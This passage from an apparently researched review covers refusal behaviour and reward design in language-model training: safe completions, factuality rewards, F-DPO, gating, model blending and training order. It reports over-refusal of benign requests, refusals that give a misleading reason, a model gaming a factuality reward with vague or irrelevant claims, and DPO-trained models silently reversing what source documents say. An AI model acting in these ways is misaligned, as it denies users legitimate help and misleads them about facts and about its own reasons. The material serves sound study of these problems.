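Later methods tried to give models more useful options than refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes several. Constitutional AI replaces some human labels with a model's critiques. Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm. Rule-Based Rewards break a written policy into clauses for finer feedback, and deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the policy before it replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

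OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. This method is based on evaluating the model's replies instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The older approach had led o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to give full technical details for igniting fireworks in response to one request but refuse another request for the same information.

In the new method, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

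$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, the possible replies compare as follows:

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Detailed instructions for stealing a car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness. Even when a request has no safe answer, the model can raise that score by explaining why it is refusing and offering a constructive alternative.

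Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Among safe replies, helpfulness as graded by a model rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones.

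Part of that last gain follows from the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3. Replacing "Sorry" with a paragraph of advice raises the score whether or not the user wanted the advice. People also preferred the new replies, however. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy:

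| Human judgement | Refusal training → safe completions, controlled pair | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

The rest of the comparisons were ties. The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On biology prompts with a potential for harm, graders put 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies in the two most harmful categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The second comparison is less informative about the training method, because the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

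These reviewers evaluated the finished models, and the safety score used in training came from a written policy. So the experiment is good evidence that people like safe completions, but it doesn't show that human preferences would have produced them. Neither h nor s measures factual accuracy separately, so a general answer could score well while containing errors.

### Whether a refusal gives the real reason

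When a model could answer but won't, saying that it can't gives the user the wrong reason if they take the words literally. In the fireworks example, o3 wrote "Under policy we must refuse" in its reasoning, then told the user only that it couldn't help.

Whether this is dishonest depends on how people understand "can't". Most people understand that a bank clerk who "can't" discuss another customer's account is following a rule. The phrase is more misleading when the user has no way to tell whether the model is following a rule or doesn't know the answer. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and gets "I can't answer that" may conclude that nobody knows whether the combination is safe.

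Röttger and colleagues found a clearer misstatement. Llama 2 with its original system prompt called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. Without the prompt, the same model explained how to do it. This suggests that it could understand the question. But the system prompt may also have changed how it interpreted the words, in which case the reply was mistaken rather than dishonest. Röttger and colleagues describe these cases as anecdotal and suggest studying them alongside research on when models lie.

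Safe-completion training should help, because its helpfulness score rewards transparent refusals. But the grader scores the prompt and the final reply and may not know why the model refused, so the score rewards reasons that look transparent to the grader. Partial answers also create a new way to mislead. If a model gives an overview without mentioning that it has withheld the details, a reader may assume that the overview is all it knows. Such an answer can still fail the broader test of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues proposed, even if every sentence in it is true.

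### Recent models

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had refused 0.08% of benign test requests and Opus 4 had refused 0.05%. The margins of error were larger than the rates, so these results do not show a real difference between the models. Anthropic used its own prompts, so the rates cannot be compared with the much higher ones from OR-Bench's harder subset.

Over-refusal remained low in 2026, but not for every kind of request. Anthropic reported very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. On coding requests related to cybersecurity, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the pattern is reversed. Mythos 5.1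 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. (Version 5.2 followed in November.)

These rates describe the model, but users may also encounter separate classifiers that block requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some benign uses. In August, it reduced the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to curb such mistakes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but this change doesn't show what raters prefer.

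Anthropic hires people to choose between replies and test for safety problems, and also trains its models towards the values in a written constitution. Both affect when a model refuses, so the finished model's refusal rate can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Bai and colleagues provide much better evidence of that effect, because they directly changed the mix of human comparisons and measured how the reward model responded.

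### Spillover between abstention and refusal

"I'm sorry, but I can't answer that" could mean that a model doesn't know the answer or that a rule forbids it from answering. Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know might therefore also make it refuse more, and training it to refuse might make it abstain more. Abstention can spread well beyond the questions it was meant for. The R-Tuning model, for example, declined most of the grade-school maths problems it was given. Those problems don't sound harmful, so the result doesn't show whether refusals of sensitive but harmless requests would also rise.

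Preference training might lead a factuality-trained model that has learned to abstain to refuse sensitive requests more often but admit ignorance less often. In the data of Bai and colleagues, harmlessness comparisons favoured replies like "I can't answer that", yet the resulting reward model gave a lower score to "I don't know" in the election example.

Anthropic's recent models suggest that abstention can change without a large change in over-refusal. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more correct answers and more wrong ones, while both models rarely refused benign requests. But over-refusal was already so low in Mythos 5 that it could hardly have fallen further, and the two models differ in other ways.

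Automatic scoring can also make abstention training appear to spill over into over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues tried counting any reply that began with a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal. This method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe questions, compared with 8.4% when people read the replies. One reply was miscounted because it began with condolences for the user's dead hamster. The method would also count "I'm sorry, I don't know" as a refusal, so abstention training could raise the measured over-refusal rate without making the model more cautious about harm. A sound test would label the reason for each non-answer and include harmless questions on sensitive subjects that the model is known to be able to answer.

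## Reward designs that combine human preferences with factual accuracy

A preference label doesn't record why raters preferred one answer, so training on it can reinforce an error along with the detail they liked. Developers can measure accuracy separately, but then they have to combine two scores that sometimes rank answers differently.

### The weight at which the ranking flips

The two answers about Mary I show how much depends on the combination. The full answer has a factual precision of 80% and the thin one 100%. Suppose the full answer gets a preference reward of 1, because the raters missed the invented battle, and the thin one gets 0. A developer then adds precision to the preference reward with weight w:

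$$r = r_{\text{pref}} + w \cdot \text{precision}.$$

The full answer then scores 1 + 0.8w and the thin one scores w, so the thin answer scores higher once w exceeds 5. In general, the ranking flips where w equals the gap in preference divided by the gap in precision.

This makes the right weight depend on length. If the full answer had 50 claims and only the battle was false, its precision would be 98%, and the thin answer would win only with a weight above 50. A weight tuned on short answers would therefore penalize false claims far too little in long ones. A fixed penalty for each false claim doesn't have this problem, because any penalty above 1 reverses the ranking regardless of length.

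A third answer omits the battle from the full answer and keeps the other four claims, all of which are true. If raters give it 0.9 because it is slightly less dramatic, it beats the thin answer at every weight and the full answer when w exceeds 0.5. The developer has to choose between detail and accuracy only if the model can't write this corrected version.

### What counts as a trade-off

Two qualities trade off when a model can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. Models in this position form a frontier. A model below the frontier can still improve on both, so if its accuracy rises while its win rate falls, the training method may have caused the drop.

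Suppose a model could make five claims about someone, with chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 30% of being true. It traces the frontier by adding claims in order of certainty:

| Claims in the answer | Expected true claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| The most certain one | 0.95 | 95% |
| The two most certain | 1.85 | 93% |
| The three most certain | 2.65 | 88% |
| The four most certain | 3.15 | 79% |
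| All five | 3.45 | 69% |
| The first, fourth and fifth | 1.75 | 58% |

The first five rows show a trade-off between detail and precision. The last row is a poor selection, because choosing the two most certain claims instead would give more true claims and higher precision. Training can move a model from the last row to the frontier by improving its ability to identify which of its claims are likely to be true. The model would need more factual knowledge to go beyond the frontier.

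One training run produces only one combination of helpfulness and honesty, so it can't show how far either can improve without reducing the other. A developer has to train several models, with different rewards or different weights on the same rewards, and look for any that beat the others on both qualities.

### Weighted sums and separate reward models

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a weighted sum of precision, detail and an AI judge's preference as the reward. The corrections for stated confidence, agreement with false beliefs and abstention also each adjust the reward for one quality that the main score neglects. A weighted sum is easy to write down, but each new weight requires another training run. The model will also improve whichever term is easiest to raise.

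Amatya and colleagues checked several factuality rewards by using each one to score the answers of all the trained models. A reward should at least rank the model it trained above the starting model, but FLAME's reward ranked the starting model's answers above FLAME's own. The three-part reward scored the model trained on it above the others, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check.

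The scores in a summed reward can come from separate models. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines a human preference model with one checker for factuality and another for instruction-following, and a further component merges the results. This takes more computation per answer, but developers can give the factuality checker evidence that the human raters never saw. They can also see which score rose during training.

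In the thesis *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) built a reward from probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Training on this reward improved accuracy on the target set of yes-or-no questions without hurting general ability. A probe reward needs no human preferences and comes closer to measuring honesty than a fact-checker does, though Macijauskas treats honesty and truthfulness as the same thing.

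Averaging the scores is only one way to merge them. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for preference and 0.5 for accuracy, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. The average favours the first answer (0.70 to 0.65), while taking the lower of the two scores favours the second (0.6 to 0.5). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are limits of a single formula,

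$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the reward models. A large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the minimum. A third rule, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution.

The theory behind taking the minimum score treats the reward models as uncertain estimates of the same quantity, so disagreement suggests that one of them may be wrong. But a preference model and a fact-checker measure different things, so they can disagree about a response without either being wrong. Taking the lower score is then a choice not to let a high preference score make up for poor accuracy. The theory applies more directly to a group of preference models, where taking the minimum could stop a language model from exploiting the errors of any one of them.

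### Correcting the preference pairs

Another approach is to fix the data before training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced F-DPO, which adds a label h to every answer in a preference dataset, with h = 0 if the answer is factual and h = 1 if it contains a hallucination.

The method first swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

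$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w.$$

Here m measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, on a log scale. After the swaps, Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, so the loss is ordinary DPO when both answers have the same label.

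The recommended λ is 100, which makes the margin λΔh very strong. F-DPO weights each pair in an update by σ(β(λΔh − m)). With β = 0.1, the weight in ordinary DPO, which has no margin, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 by the time m reaches 50, so the model has almost stopped learning from the pair. In F-DPO, the weight at that point is still 0.993 for pairs that differ in factuality (Δh = 1), so the model keeps learning from them for much longer.

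Accuracy thus takes priority over preference, but it is measured only with a yes-or-no label. If the full answer about Mary is labeled hallucinated and the thin one factual, the thin one ranks higher however much raters liked the detail. When both answers contain errors, the ranking depends only on preference, so an answer with five errors can rank above an answer with one.

Chaduvula and colleagues labelled pairs from the Skywork collection, whose preferences come from both people and models. They used GPT-4o-mini as the labeller and added synthetic errors to some answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality on held-out prompts:

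| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, and better than the starting model on all but Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary DPO's rate was 8.0%. Swapping alone lowered it to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. Helpfulness scores on the held-out prompts also rose for every model.

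The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, where F-DPO changed the hallucination rate by two percentage points or less from the starting model. Qwen3 8B hallucinated slightly more often after training (1.7% to 3.0%) and became less helpful (8.21 to 8.00 out of 10). Most of these models already had low hallucination rates on AlpacaEval, so they had little room to improve.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could learn the grader's errors. GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores also mixed in safety. In one published example, it gave a reply about breaking encryption 1 out of 10 for factuality because the reply promoted illegal acts, and gave a partial refusal 9. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from extra refusals. On a sample, though, the grader's scores correlated well with human scores (0.8).

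The labelling prompt tells the model to mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague or leaves out critical facts. The thin answer about Mary might be marked as hallucinated for that reason, and F-DPO would then keep the preference for the full answer.

#### Correctness first, preference second

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar ordering for maths and multiple-choice questions. An AI labeller checks each final answer against the known solution, ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and then ranks the correct ones by their reasoning. Two wrong answers count as a tie, so, unlike in F-DPO, style can't affect their ranking. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the labeller's agreement with people from 48% to 82%.

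They also trained a model on ordinary AI preferences. People preferred its answers to the starting model's but found fewer of them satisfactory, mainly because more were incorrect. The share of satisfactory answers fell by 4.58% with ordinary AI preferences and rose by 2.08% with the corrected ones. The test had 240 prompts, so these changes appear to correspond to only 11 fewer and 5 more satisfactory answers.

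Checking correctness raised the cost of AI labelling only slightly, from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 for nine answers to a prompt. The paper gives the cost of human labelling as about ¥150 per prompt, although its own price of ¥6.3 per pair comes to ¥227 for 36 pairs. The method only works for prompts with a known solution, which rules out tasks such as writing a biography.

### Accuracy as a pass mark

A developer can also treat accuracy as a constraint and look for the model people like best among those that reach a required level of precision. In practice, this is a weighted sum in which training raises w until the model meets the requirement. A gate is stricter because it applies to each answer and gives no reward to one that fails.

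In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward based on evidence from the web. They saved up to ten relevant web pages for each training prompt. During training, a search tool finds the passages closest to the model's answer, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

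This reward has no preference term. It relies on starting from a fully post-trained model and on the KL penalty to keep that model's good qualities. In the ideal solution, the probability of every passing answer is multiplied by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. If the starting model favours clear answers over muddled ones, the trained model will still do so among the answers that pass.

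A gate that passes only error-free answers shifts the model towards brevity, because short answers pass more often. Suppose a model gives full answers 80% of the time and short ones 20%, and that 10% of the full answers and 60% of the short ones are free of errors. Short answers then make up 60% of those that pass.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The middle column averages two tests of long answers, and AlpacaEval's AI judge supplied the win rate:

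| Training | Incorrect claims | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on factual precision | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, AI judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, gate | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The gate beat VeriScore on both measures, so improving accuracy did not require the 12.5-point fall in win rate seen under VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore model had learned to write vague, safe statements and to add true but irrelevant ones. On biographies, the gate reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The starting model must have been well below the frontier, since it could drop about 16 incorrect claims per biography while losing almost no correct ones.

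Using the AI judge's quality rating as the reward, the design here closest to ordinary preference training, made the model less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

The gate rejects an answer only if the retrieved passages contradict it, so an invented detail passes if none of them mentions the subject. In one ablation with a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the weight prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the good win rate partly reflects how they chose the final model.

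Each reward takes a lot of compute because it requires looking up evidence. A verifier that read the whole answer in one pass was two to four times as fast as VeriScore, which extracts and checks each claim, but running it still took four copies on a cluster of eight high-end chips.

#### Paying for fuller answers

In December 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar gate and tried to stop the answers from shrinking. For long answers, their reward is

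$$r = g - 0.2\,f - 0.2\,d,$$

where g is 1 only if evidence supports every claim, f is 1 for garbled or repetitive text, and d is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 0 for a rich one. Short answers had a simpler reward based on known solutions.

The results for Qwen3-4B are below. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims gives the last column:

| Test | Claims that were correct | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
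|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On biographies, the model dropped mostly false claims, as happened with the gate of Chen, Asai and colleagues. On the other two tests it was already accurate, and it lost many true claims to avoid a few false ones. An all-or-nothing gate encourages this. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 10 passes 60%. A detailed answer gains at most 0.2 in reward over a bare one, so adding claims raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of passing by less than 20 points. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which would have discouraged such large changes in length.

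They tried two other ways to encourage detail:

- A win-rate reward gave the model a point if an AI judge found its answer more informative than the starting model's, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the starting model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway.
- A claim-count reward paid for the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. Answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

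The experiment doesn't establish the fundamental trade-off between detail and accuracy that Wang and colleagues describe, because the claim-count reward rewards false claims as much as true ones. A fairer test would reward only supported claims, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did when they raised both precision and detail, though partly through padding.

The findings of the two gate studies also conflict on whether an all-or-nothing score is better than a graded one. Wang and colleagues found little difference between the two, though individual claims were slightly more accurate with the graded score. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score, the model's general quality still fell. Reading the answer as a whole may therefore matter more than scoring it all-or-nothing. The choice of judge also matters, since Wang and colleagues got worse results with a different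 one in early trials.

### Blending trained models

All the designs so far combine the two goals during training or in its data. Blending does it afterwards. Developers train a separate copy of a model for each goal and average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots$$

With blending, changing the balance between rewards takes minutes of arithmetic and a new round of tests, whereas a weighted reward needs a new training run. Blending is therefore a quick way to explore trade-offs between rewards, though each copy has the flaws of the reward used to train it.

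Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared blending with training one model on all the data together. Most of the preference labels came from GPT-4 Turbo. "Honesty" in their results is a score on a hallucination test, so it is closer to truthfulness:

| | Llama 3 8B: helpfulness / honesty | Mistral 7B: helpfulness / honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 / 53.5 | 41.7 / 62.2 |
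| Trained on honesty data only | 59.0 / 54.7 | 40.6 / 65.2 |
| Trained on pooled data, simple mix | 59.7 / 54.7 | 41.7 / 62.0 |
| Trained on pooled data, conflicts filtered out | 60.4 / 55.6 | 42.5 / 62.1 |
| Plain average of separate models | 59.6 / 57.8 | 42.4 / 60.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' blend | 59.6 / 58.2 | 43.2 / 61.5 |

For Llama, the filtered pool was better for helpfulness and the blends were better for honesty. For Mistral, training on honesty data alone raised the honesty score by three points, but both blends scored lower on honesty than the starting model, so averaging can evidently lose what one of the copies learned.

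The 15% average gain for Llama over the starting model is weak evidence on this question, because about three quarters of it comes from better safety and refusal scores. The helpfulness score mostly measures accuracy in maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. It includes only one test of open conversation, and the researchers average that test's ten-point scores with percentages, so it has almost no effect on the helpfulness score. Whether people would prefer the blended models remains unknown.

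### Does the order of training matter?

In theory, it shouldn't. Suppose factuality training with strength η₁ comes first, and preference training with strength η₂ then starts from the result. The ideal outcome is

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{\eta_2 r_{\text{pref}}} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{\eta_1 r_{\text{acc}} + \eta_2 r_{\text{pref}}}.$$

Reversing the stages or training on both rewards together gives the same model, but preference training can still cancel the gain in accuracy. If r_acc is precision and η₁ is 10, factuality training divides the odds of the full answer about Mary, relative to the thin one, by e² (about 7.4). Preference training with η₂ = 2 then multiplies them by e², which restores the original odds. This assumes that developers measure the second KL penalty from the factuality-trained model. If they measure it from the original model instead, the ideal outcome is π₀e^{η₂r_pref},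 and the first stage has no effect on it.

Real training stops short of the ideal and affects more than the examples it uses, so order can matter in practice. FLAME's model kept most of its factual lead through ordinary preference training. Chaduvula and colleagues ran the same order on Qwen2.5 14B and tested it with multiple-choice TruthfulQA:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Factual SFT | 39.3% |
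| Factual SFT, then ordinary DPO | 45.2% |
| Ordinary DPO only | 47.2% |
| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 56.1% |
| F-DPO only | 58.5% |

Factual SFT lowered the model's score by almost 11 points, so preference training had no gain to erase, and it raised the score. F-DPO, which combines preferences and factuality labels in a single stage, gave the best result. Its advantage may not come from joint training alone, because F-DPO learns from comparisons of true and false answers, while factual SFT only imitates true ones.

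Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, isolated the effect of order better by using DPO for both stages, with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change:

| First goal, then second | First goal after stage one | First goal after stage two |
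|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Honest, then instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The first two rows use human comparisons from Bai and colleagues, and in both, the second stage undid part of the first stage's effect. Training for verbosity also undid more than half of the gain in coherence, and any preference stage that rewards length could do the same.

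The training preserved honesty, but probably because the AI labels for honesty and instruction-following mostly favoured the same answers. Training on instruction-following alone produced an honesty score of 84.3%, higher than training on honesty did. Labels from human raters who can't check facts would match factual accuracy much less often. The study scored fixed pairs of answers and did not test factuality.

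Bhandari and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the directions in which the two goals push the model's parameters. The directions were almost at right angles in every case, so the second goal wasn't directly reversing the first. They suggest drift, or simply the lack of further practice on the first goal. (Directions in a space with millions of dimensions tend to be close to right angles anyway, so this is weak evidence.)

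If lack of practice is the cause, replaying some factuality data during preference training should help, as it did for biographies in FLAME's complete method. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) compares joint and sequential training on the same preference data to check that they don't lead to substantially different behaviour. Its experiments use small models, including one with 135 million parameters, and don't address factuality. No study has yet compared sequential training, joint training and replay using human preferences and starting from a model with a measured factual gain.

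Such a comparison would need to measure how faithfully the model reports source documents, as well as the truth of its own claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model accepts and the other made a claim it rejects. After SFT, Tülu 3 8B summarised the first kind faithfully 6.3 percentage points more often than the second. After DPO, the gap was 26.1 points. For the 70B version, the share of faithful summaries of the second kind on safety-related subjects fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. In 46.9% of cases, the model now reported the opposite of what the document said, without telling the reader.

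DPO still widened the gap by 11.5 points in a run without safety examples in the training data, so those examples aren't the whole explanation. A fact-checker that compares claims with the web would count many of these reversals as improvements, since the opposite of a false claim is usually true. The reward that Wang and colleagues use for questions about a supplied document would catch the reversals, because it checks each claim against that document.
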